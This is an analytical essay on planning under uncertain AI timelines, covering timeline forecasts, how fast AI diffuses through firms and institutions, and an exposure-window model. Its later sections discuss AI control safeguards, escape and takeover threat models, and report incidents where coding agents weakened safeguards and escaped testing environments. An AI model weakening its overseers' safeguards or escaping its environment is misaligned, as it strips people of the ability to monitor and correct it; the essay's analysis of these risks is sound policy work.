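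Planning around a single date can be badly misleading for programmes whose benefits build up year by year. Suppose the transition is equally likely to come in three years or in fifteen, and a judicial training scheme takes five years to set up. The scheme would provide no benefit in the early case and ten years of benefit in the late case, an average of five years. An official who plans around the early date would cancel it, and one who plans around the average date of nine years would underestimate its benefit at four years. Because the scheme can't do less than nothing in the early case, a wider spread around the same average date makes a slow programme of this kind look better.

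Real forecasts imply very different discounts. Ord's estimate gives about a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, so a two-year project would lose less than a tenth of its value. If the arrival of superhuman AI is enough to make a project worthless, the AI Futures Project's odds imply that a project taking effect at the end of 2027 would lose 35–65% of its value, and a two-year project would lose more.

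The official also has to allow for a slowdown, which the November forecasts deliberately leave out. To use invented numbers, a 70% chance of a transition within two years without a slowdown falls to 49% if there is a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. Lifland and colleagues call for such a slowdown, through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they succeeded, fraud and court backlogs would have more years to build up, so campaigners for a pause have some reason to want work on those problems to continue.

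### Where effort does the most good

The most likely date is not always the best one to plan for. The official might think 2027 is the most likely year and still do more good by preparing for 2035, if the same money would achieve much more should the later date turn out to be right. An effort's leverage on a particular timeline is how much good it does if that timeline turns out to be true.

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor modelled this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, the source of the earlier formula with *p* and *V*. They call the value of lowering the risk of takeover "takeover impact" and the value of improving a future without one "trajectory impact". Each is the product of two numbers, the first depending on what the funder does and the second on how well the world is doing anyway. People who compare timelines usually consider only the first number.

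To estimate how the value of the future varies, MacAskill and Taylor considered full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in reaching a future close to the best possible one, and that any of four failures in the next century would probably prevent this. They then guessed the chance of avoiding each failure, given no takeover and none of the failures listed before it.

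| Chance of avoiding the failure (Taylor / MacAskill) | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people control nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Another catastrophe, such as war or a pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Too few people with good enough values hold power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People fail to think well about values, or to trade fairly between them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |

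Multiplying each column gives a score for each date. Taylor's scores are 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and MacAskill's are 0.044 and 0.068. From these they conclude that the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. They also report that it is worth 55–90% more than if it comes in 2045. The top of that second range looks too high, because Taylor's four guesses for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14. Using 0.157 would reduce her estimate from about 90% to 75%.

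The risk of extreme concentration of power explains most of the differences between timelines. On the 2027 timeline, takeoff is probably faster, and Taylor puts the risk of a coup in the United States at about 22% if it gains a decisive lead, compared with 7% on the 2045 timeline. On later timelines, China is more likely to lead, and MacAskill and Taylor both think extreme concentration of power is much more likely under Chinese dominance. Someone who disagrees about China could easily reverse the ranking of 2035 and 2045. When they began, they both expected the longest timelines to look best, and they warn that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, might have favoured the shortest.

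Their result still implies that cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point on a 2035 timeline does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points on a 2027 timeline. The likelihood of each timeline also matters. If a funder thinks 2027 is three times as likely as 2035, and the future is worth 50% more on the later timeline, the same cut in risk has twice the expected value on the earlier one. The funder should then prepare for 2035 only if the same money would cut the risk at least twice as much there.

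On this test, Forethought's note tends to favour short timelines for people who can start work immediately and later ones for funders, who need time to spend large sums well. A later and slower takeoff might also give funders a long period to hire AIs as researchers while humans still control them. These AIs would be much easier to hire in large numbers than people.

Trajectory work, which the anti-deception grant more closely resembles, is different because its value depends on the chance of avoiding takeover. MacAskill and Taylor think that chance is higher on longer timelines because more people will have worked on safety and takeoff will probably be slower. They are unsure whether the work itself would achieve more. Another decade would bring more money and better ideas, but the people who now have influence at the leading AI companies may have lost it by then. The long-run case for the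 anti-deception grant is therefore weaker for an official who is certain about 2027 than for one who gives 2045 a real chance.

### The case for acting mainly on short timelines

Many people who accept that the date is uncertain still think most effort should go towards preparing for early arrival. One of them, replying to Ord, gave about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. This person wanted most people to concentrate on the early part of that distribution, even though it is wide.

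Each person's work on the transition will matter more if it comes soon, because few people will have had time to work on it. By 2040, governments, charities and companies will have joined in. It is also easier to make useful plans for AI systems, companies and officials that already exist than for whatever replaces them.

The risk may also be concentrated in the early years. Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance and carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, while later arrival has a 75% chance and carries a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 7.5 percentage points of risk and later arrival 3.75. Two-thirds of the risk comes from early arrival even though it is less likely, so someone whose only aim is to prevent catastrophe has good reason to prepare for it.

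That reasoning changes if an early arrival would almost certainly end in catastrophe. A little extra work would then barely change the odds, and the same work might achieve far more on a longer timeline, where the outcome is still in doubt. People who are extremely pessimistic about arrival in 2027 can therefore have a reason to prepare for arrival in 2040. The early years deserve most of the effort only if they are dangerous and people can still reduce the danger.

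The argument I find most persuasive for planning around short timelines is that it's easier to recover if the guess is wrong. People who prepare for an early transition will have time to make new plans if it comes late, and much of their work will still be useful, but people who prepare for a late transition can't recover the lost years if it comes early. So it seems sensible to do the urgent work now and the rest later, if there is still time.

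Waiting until the date is clearer works well for research that a team can start at any time and finish quickly, but badly for projects whose steps have to happen in order. A funder who waits until 2034 to begin training judges, or to build a network of specialists in AI fraud, will not have experienced people in 2035. More money can't shorten every stage, so putting off such work may amount to deciding against it.

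This case also doesn't establish that near-term harms deserve less attention. Neglect and early danger are reasons to favor control research over work that is slow to produce results. They give little reason to oppose giving fraud investigators better tools this winter, which would also help on a short timeline. The official would need to compare that project directly with control research.

### A portfolio with some slow work in it

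Ord accepts much of the case for hedging against early arrival. He wants governments, universities and civil society to do more of it, and he says the world will not learn the date in time to prepare. But he suspects that people already working on the AI transition have gone beyond hedging and are close to betting on an early date. He thinks they undervalue projects that need five years or more to pay off.

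Ord's own example is a book, which he expects to take about five years to plan, write, publish and have a real effect. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. A reduction of that size will rarely change the decision, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He also discounts later safety work because the field is more neglected now, so the same work may be worth more if done sooner. In some cases, he thinks this matters more than the risk of being late.

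The November forecasts lower the expected value of slow projects further. Suppose a reader gives equal weight to Ord's 20% chance within five years and to another forecaster's 80%. The combined chance is 50%, so the book keeps half its value. It then has to be more than twice as good as the best quick project to be the better choice, compared with 1.25 times on Ord's figures alone. Some slow projects would still be good enough, though fewer than Ord had in mind.

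Ord supports his view with projects that grew for years. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago he had to ask what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these successes in hindsight, and they had a decade or more to grow, so they are better evidence of how much a slow project can achieve than of how often one succeeds.

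Ord also points out that the world could be very different if transformative AI arrives in 2035. Other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and unemployment might be in double digits. Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies would be out of date. People might also have stopped listening to those who had warned of an imminent transition, and Ord advises against saying things that would discredit them if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive.

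In that world, near-term harms would have had nine more years to grow, and slow work on them would have had time to mature. A funder making several grants can prepare for both cases by putting most of its money into work that produces results soon and some into work that needs a decade. Individuals can specialise more than funders. A safety researcher at a leading AI company has good reason to prepare for 2027, while a secondary-school student, who can do little by then, has more to gain from preparing for 2040, even if they agree on how likely each date is.

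## How fast AI spreads through economies and institutions

The forecasts so far estimate when AI will gain certain abilities. The official also needs to know how long an ability takes to change anything outside the laboratory, because the effects of superhuman AI would arrive only after that delay. People looking at the same figures disagree about how fast AI is spreading. Many AI enthusiasts think people are adopting it faster than any earlier technology, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is spreading faster than the personal computer did.

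### A legal research tool in four stages

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a different factor slows AI at each of their four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates the model with an AI tool for legal research.

The tool begins with the invention of a better language model. GPT-4, for example, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam for lawyers. In slides about the essay, Narayanan lists "herding" as a limit on this stage, presumably meaning that too many researchers work on the same few ideas. That limit looks weak now that Anthropic's research has sped up so much. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast.

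Innovation turns the model into a product that lawyers can use. The bar exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, but a research tool also has to cite real cases correctly every time. A tool that got nine citations in ten right would do well in an exam but could get a lawyer into serious trouble in court. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability-reliability gap, and developers often need real-world experience to close it. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because their developers could put them on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so a developer may have to learn each law firm's practices separately.

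Adoption happens as lawyers start using the product and learn when to trust it. They will probably begin with tasks such as translation and sorting documents, where mistakes are easy to catch, and take longer to trust it with legal arguments. Doctors seem to have been similarly careful. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most doctors used AI for tasks including transcribing dictated notes, but the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Models have improved a great deal since then.

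Bad experiences can slow adoption too. The health software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

Diffusion, the last stage, requires firms and courts to reorganise around the tool. Law firms might have to change how they charge clients and train junior lawyers, and judges or legislators would need to decide who answers for an AI's mistakes. This stage is the hardest to predict because no lawyer can make these changes alone. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports Anthropic's warning to investors that nobody yet knows when an AI agent's actions could legally bind the organisation using it. A law firm might reasonably refuse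 to let an agent negotiate settlements until courts answer that question.

Even if AI makes lawyers more productive, the public might gain little. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their guide that legal services are so competitive that higher productivity leads to an arms race. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, the lawyers do more work, but the court may not reach a better decision.

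The stages also overlap. *Lab vs. Life* explains that developers need feedback from real use to improve their methods and products, so slow adoption can also hold back the earlier stages.

### Electric power and steam

The usual historical comparison is factory electrification. Edison opened his first central station in 1882, but the productivity gains didn't come until about 1920. Owners who put electric motors into existing factories gained little efficiency. To gain more, they had to rebuild their plants, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. They had to work out much of this by experiment, across many industries.

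An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found another reason steam power was slow. The industries using it were at first a small part of the economy, so the gains came only after 1830. A technology can transform one industry while barely affecting the national average, and this could be true of AI today. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, are the most likely to pay for AI, and hotels and restaurants are the least likely.

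The comparison with electricity is imperfect because factories needed new machinery and often a new layout to use it, whereas most people can use a new chatbot for free. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. But they think it mainly makes AI's spread feel faster, because people have to decide at once whether to use each new ability. With home computers, they had to wait years for prices to fall.

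### What the newest figures count

The largest numbers are for chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September, up from more than 800 million a year earlier. Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*. OpenAI's figure covers people who used ChatGPT in a given week, while Alphabet's covers people who used Gemini at least once in a month. Adding the two would count many people twice. Both companies count someone who asks for a recipe the same as someone who works with a chatbot all day.

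Estimates of AI use at work range from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. The lowest comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, tracks the results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by number of employees. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with a survey of workers and one of executives. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares it with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey and payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending.

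| Source | Date | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, in Kent Applied | Survey to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | US businesses with employees that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Census, in Bonney and colleagues | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | The same, weighted by number of employees |
| Worker survey, in Allen | November 2025 | 41% | US workers who use generative AI at work |
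| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | 55.9% | Businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month |
| Executive survey, in Allen | November 2025 | 78% | Share of US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Respondents in 97 countries whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

Large firms use AI more and employ most people, so weighting survey answers by employees raises the measured adoption rate. Allen attributed most of the gap between the Census figure, then 18%, and the executives' 78% to differences in which firms the surveys sampled and how they weighted the answers. But weighting the Census answers by employees raises the figure only to 32%, so weighting explains less of the gap than he supposed. Much of the rest probably comes from the wording of the questions, or from pressure on executives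 to report that they use AI.

The Census survey is still the best guide to the trend, as long as the question stays the same. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% by late 2025. The Census Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share immediately jumped to about 17%. With that wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in the question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and the share has hardly changed.

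In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averages six surveys and gets a share of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees. Willison also recalls a September 2025 chart that appeared to show AI use falling at large companies, which is a good reason not to read much into a few surveys.

Surveys suggest that heavy use of AI is less common. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *How many Americans are using AI* (USAFacts, 2026) reports that in June 2025, more than half of American adults said someone in their household had recently used AI, but only 4.5% said they had used it instead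 of hiring a person. All these surveys predate the latest AI agents, so heavy use has probably grown.

Revenue has grown much faster than the number of users. Anthropic took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 1,127% in a year, while the Census share of firms using AI rose by about two-fifths over roughly the same period. Most of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay according to how much data the models process, as MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains. If a firm that already uses AI gives its agents ten times as much work, Anthropic's revenue rises but the number of firms using AI does not. Some of Anthropic's growth may also be business that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI, because the share of firms paying OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025.

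National productivity figures show no clear sign of AI. In *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026), the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Many other things affect output, so a small contribution from AI could be hard to detect. But nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also reported that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three.

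### Trying, relying and reorganising

Much of the disagreement about how fast AI spreads comes from treating three kinds of use as one. The first is occasional use, which a person could easily give up. The second is reliance, where a person plans their work assuming the tool will be available. The third is reorganisation, where an organisation changes jobs, budgets or rules to suit the tool.

Suppose everyone in a firm of 100 people has tried a chatbot, so a survey finds 100% adoption. Ten of them rely on it for two hours of an eight-hour day, which is 2.5% of the firm's working time. If they get a quarter more done in those hours, the firm's output rises by about 0.6%. A year later, the same ten people have learned to run AI agents in the background, and the firm pays the AI company ten times as much. Adoption is still 100%, and output may be up by only another percent or two because nobody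 has reorganised the other 90 jobs.

The invented numbers are close to some real ones. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125–0.875 percentage points, which also implies that people got about a quarter more done in each hour with AI.

People can also have access to an ability for a long time without using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, hundreds of millions of people could use them, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users did on any given day.

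### Patel and Amodei on what holds AI back

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged the idea of a diffusion lag in February 2026, when he interviewed Anthropic's chief executive in *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*. Patel called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because it can read the company's messages and files in minutes, its copies can share what they know, and an employer who has vetted one copy can deploy more. Hiring people is much harder, yet the world pays them over $50 trillion a year in wages. In Patel's view, if firms still hire people for work that AI can supposedly do, the AI probably lacks some ability the work requires.

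Amodei replied that the abilities of AI models and their use in the economy are both growing exponentially and fast, but use lags behind. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, though not infinitely fast. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer can easily set it up, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups because it has to pass legal and security checks, executives have to justify the cost, and someone has to plan how 3,000 developers will start using it.

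Amodei heads a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in saying that customers will come. But he also described a costly decision that depends on how far revenue lags behind AI's abilities. He guessed that a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI that matches Nobel Prize winners, was one to three years away, and that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or at most five. Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and he said that misjudging growth by a single year could bankrupt it. He therefore bought less than his forecast of AI's abilities alone would have justified.

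Patel's best evidence was his own business. His video editors spend months learning what he and his audience like. He has tried for years to build AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, and he rates the models' work at perhaps seven out of ten. He can't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people. Since Patel wants to automate this work and has no large bureaucracy to stop him, the more likely explanation for his still hiring people is that the models lack an ability he needs. Amodei partly conceded the point, saying that AI still had to become more reliable at operating a computer. He also said that models already learn a good deal by reading a large amount of material at once, as a coding agent does with a firm's existing code. Patel thought coding might be unusual, because the code already records much of what a new employee would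 have to learn.

Events since February fit Amodei's account of the pace. He put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $10 billion at the start of the year and guessed that growth would slow somewhat during the year. Tenfold annual growth would have brought revenue to about $68 billion by the end of October, but it reached about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Part of that total came from a surge in a single month, and Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate* that Anthropic has warned growth may slow sharply. Growth will have to slow eventually, because at tenfold a year revenue would rise from about 0.16% of Patel's $50 trillion to the whole amount in under three years.

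Revenue would grow quickly if firms were overcoming the obstacles to using existing models, but also if new models could do jobs that older ones couldn't, so fast growth doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The reason firms hold back matters for the official's forecast. If it is mainly that AI lacks abilities they need, today's adoption figures are a poor guide to how fast superhuman AI would spread, because it would lack very few abilities. If the main obstacles are approvals, habits and laws, more of the current delay would remain.

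Researchers could track whether use of a model grows while the model itself stays the same. If it does, that would suggest people had needed time or a better product. For example, use of the "thinking" models rose dramatically after OpenAI had ChatGPT choose the model automatically. The ability had been available for most of a year, and this product change removed much of the delay in adoption.

If firms' use of AI rose suddenly when a better model arrived, while their approval procedures stayed the same, that would support Patel's view. Amodei himself gave some evidence of this kind. He said many large companies were taking procurement shortcuts to get Claude Code, after moving much more slowly when Anthropic offered them ordinary access to its models. If companies can speed up approval for a product they badly want, some of the delay may have happened only because they didn't want the earlier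 product very much.

Small firms offer another test of whether bureaucracy is the main obstacle. They have fewer approvals to get through, so if it is, they should already be handing whole jobs to AI. In the Census data, 23.3% of businesses with one to four employees use AI, compared with 40.7% of the largest. This seems to count against the bureaucratic explanation, but many small businesses are restaurants or builders with less use for AI, and a large firm counts as using AI even if only one department does. A fair test would compare the work that small and large firms in the same industry give to AI.

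The most direct test would build on Patel's comparison of AI to a new employee. An employer could give a person and an AI the same job, with the same access to files and colleagues, and measure their work after one month and after six. If the person keeps improving and the AI does not, the AI lacks an ability. If the AI does the job equally well at lower cost and the employer still prefers the person, the obstacle is trust, habit or law.

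Both explanations are probably right in different places. A small business that wants to automate a task but can't is most likely waiting for a better model, while a bank that has a suitable model but a long queue of security checks is waiting for its own staff to complete them.

### Different lags for consumers, firms and institutions

Consumers can start using a new AI capability within days because they don't need anyone's permission. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users in two months. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these were curious early adopters, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. Growth then picked up, and ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users less than four years after launch. People take longer to make a tool a habit than to try it, but they can still do so within a few years.

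Firms take longer because many people have to agree. Almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, about a quarter of American businesses use AI in any two-week period, and most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had noticed no effect on productivity. Amodei estimates one to five years between very capable AI and trillions in revenue, which is mainly a guess about how fast businesses will buy it. That is far shorter than the roughly forty years factories needed to adopt electricity, and nobody has yet observed a technology of the kind he describes.

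Public institutions are usually even slower to adopt new technology. American air traffic control relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 ways organisations use algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still use decades-old statistical methods, partly because officials can understand them.

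Institutions can move quickly in an emergency. Amodei noted that Covid vaccines reached the public in about a year and a half, whereas campaigners are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the first vaccine. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced new limits on trading. These cases suggest that how fast institutions respond depends heavily on how urgent people think a problem is and whether one authority can act alone.

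A single use of AI can involve all of these lags. A person suing without a lawyer needs only a chatbot, but a law firm needs a tested product and a policy on client confidentiality. The court that receives their filings may have to wait for legislators to fund more judges.

The official therefore can't add a single delay to a three-year forecast to predict when AI will change the world. If a company released superhuman AI to the public in 2029 and institutions kept adapting at their present speed, litigants could be using it within days, while large law firms might take a year or more to approve it. Courts could still be working under rules written for human lawyers well into the 2030s.

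## Whether slow diffusion limits both kinds of harm

People who answer the official by pointing to slow diffusion often make two claims without separating them. The first is that slow diffusion reduces both near-term and takeoff harms, because AI does little damage until people use it. The second is that it leaves years for courts, public debate and other social systems to deteriorate before any takeoff harm arrives. These claims are hard to reconcile. If AI takes a long time to reach the places where it could do dramatic harm, it may take just as long to reach the places where it could do ordinary harm, in which case social systems would deteriorate little during the extra years.

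So the claim about deterioration must also assume that near-term harms arrive with a shorter delay than takeoff harms. Evidence that AI in general spreads slowly doesn't support that assumption, because it applies to both kinds of harm.

The claim that slow diffusion reduces harm also has a weakness, because a delayed harm isn't necessarily a smaller one. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that they are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it argues that slow adoption reveals something about institutions and little about the technology, or about the world in fifty years. Delay helps people who use it to prepare. A bank that has five years before cloned voices defeat its telephone security can replace the system in time, but if it does nothing it will lose the same money later.

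### A model of the exposure window

The exposure window is the stretch of time in which near-term harms operate before takeoff changes the situation. The following model of it is the writer's own simplification. It has three quantities, all in years:

- *C* is the time from now until superhuman AI exists.
- *M* is the lag between present AI abilities and a near-term harm, counted from now.
- *K* is the lag between the arrival of superhuman AI and takeoff harm.

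Near-term harm begins *M* years from now and takeoff harm begins *C* + *K* years from now. The window is *C* + *K* − *M* years, or zero if that is negative. The table gives four cases in which superhuman AI arrives in two years.

| Near-term lag (*M*) | Takeoff lag (*K*) | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 0 | None |
| 6 months | 5 years | 6.5 years |
| 6 months | 0 | 1.5 years |

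When both lags are five years, they cancel out and the window is two years, the same as with no lags. Being persuaded that all of AI's effects take five years therefore gives the official no reason to expect a longer window. If near-term harms take five years and takeoff harms are immediate, the catastrophe comes three years before the near-term harms would have begun. Slow diffusion makes the window much longer only when it delays takeoff harms and barely delays near-term harms.

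Part of the official's original reasoning holds in every case, because bringing superhuman AI a year closer shortens the window by a year, unless the window is already zero. But the proportion lost depends on the lags. Suppose the official's forecast changes from 15 years to 2. If the lags are equal, the window shrinks from 15 years to 2, a loss of 87%. If the near-term lag is six months and the takeoff lag is five years, the window shrinks from 19.5 years to 6.5, a loss of 67%.

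The model measures time but leaves out how much damage occurs in that time. It also treats each harm as starting on a single date, whereas fraud with cloned voices has already begun and may still be growing. For such a harm, *M* is zero. Next year's AI models will bring new harms, each with its own lag. When dates are uncertain, planning around an average date can underestimate the window, as with the judicial training scheme, because the window can't fall below zero.

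A bigger problem is that *K* can stand for very different events. If superhuman AI turns out badly, the window closes when the takeoff harm arrives. If it turns out well, near-term harm continues until helpful AI repairs it, which depends on how quickly courts and agencies adopt that AI. An aligned superhuman AI in 2028 might remove the danger of a takeover at once but leave the court backlog in place until 2033. The official could then see a long window even though takeoff harm never had a long lag.

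### Whether takeoff harms need diffusion

The main reason to expect a large *K* is Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise when AI is deployed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, an AI that had repeatedly rewritten its own code would still need someone to connect it to a power station before it could run the station.

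They keep this argument separate from their argument about safety. They argue that barriers to diffusion through the economy will remain however capable AI becomes. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without first making it share human aims, and that controlling it this way doesn't seem particularly hard. Their methods include auditing systems, monitoring them as they run, and giving each one only the access it needs. They point out that a reader could coherently accept one argument and reject the other. The official might expect hospitals and courts to change slowly but doubt that any company can control a superhuman system. In that case, slow diffusion through the economy would not assure the official that *K* is large.

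Their claim about outside limits is also partly a recommendation, since they say that many of these limits both do and should exist. In *Lab vs. Life*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman reduces their case to a prediction that there is no fast path to AI so general and capable that it breaks the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to resist the temptation to take humans out of the loop and skimp on other safety measures. So *K* depends partly on what people decide. A company that lets an AI run its own security shortens the lag, while a regulator that requires human approval for dangerous actions lengthens it.

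Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He argued that they had studied the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals, but that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. In the group's scenario, the most important adopters are the AI companies themselves, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. The companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and can use their newest models in their own research. Once that research produces superintelligence, they can use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Alexander accepts that barriers are higher in industry, where AI would need robots and rebuilt factories, but he doesn't think they are insurmountable.

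His reply combines a claim about *C* with a claim about *K*. Automating research inside a company would bring forward the date when superhuman AI exists, but the barriers to using that AI could remain as hard to overcome as before. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes models that improve quickly from an economy that automates itself, which still has to overcome deployment bottlenecks.

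Much of the disagreement about those barriers is about persuasion. A superhuman AI could presumably fill in a planning application perfectly, but a planning committee that dislikes the project can still reject it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander sees no reason for persuasion to stop at the human level, since someone who had met only the people of one village could hardly have predicted anyone as persuasive as Ronald Reagan. If he is right, the need for consent from officials and the public is a weaker barrier than it looks. An ordinary good argument might be enough to persuade a committee whose interests the project would serve, a case neither prediction addresses.

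#### Harms that can start inside a company

Millions of people must adopt AI before it transforms the economy, but some takeoff harms require very few adopters. To escape its developer's control, an AI system would need a way around the safeguards and computers to run on, which the developer already has. A group that used superhuman AI to seize power would need access to the system and perhaps help from part of the government or army. Gradual disempowerment, by contrast, can't happen until AI has spread through most of the economy. *K* might be close to zero for an escape and more than a decade for gradual disempowerment.

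There is already some evidence that control can fail before a product reaches the public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI said that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The same outlet reported in November that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. These incidents were far from a takeover, and the systems were well short of superhuman AI as defined earlier.

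Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that use by a company's own staff counts as deployment. That seems a fair use of the word, and it preserves their principle that risks arise on deployment. But a company can deploy a model internally within days of training it, so the principle no longer implies a long delay before risks arise.

Their case then depends on the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the task to stopping phishing, where filters that scan incoming email work better than attempts to restrict what people can write. Alexander agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better ones, but he doubts that they would work against much more capable AI. He compares the problem to espionage. Good passwords protect people from ordinary criminals, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to know that its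 own staff are loyal. Loyalty here stands for alignment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think people can do without.

The comparison assumes that AI will outmatch its guards by as much as a state agency outmatches a private citizen. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption, but the official accepted it by forecasting superhuman AI. Anyone who combines the official's forecast with Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control needs to explain why the controls would keep working.

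### Whether superhuman AI can come from an isolated laboratory

Newman asks whether developers could build such an AI in isolation. In *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to need lessons from ordinary use before each round of improvement. As an example of such a lesson, Newman describes Waymo's self-driving cars crowding into a parking lot at night and honking incessantly at one another, which engineers are unlikely to think of simulating.

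Newman also gives the other side's best replies. An AI that became superb at writing code might pick up general skills, such as planning, that help it in other fields with little practice in them. It might also adapt to existing jobs, whereas people had to redesign jobs around earlier technologies. And careful organisations may not determine how fast AI spreads, since firms that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, can outcompete those that follow them. He finds it plausible but speculative that AI could far surpass the best human thinkers.

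Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues at more length that isolation would fail. He accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In Reed's view, an isolated AI that improved itself against tests would keep getting better at the tests but fall short in the outside world.

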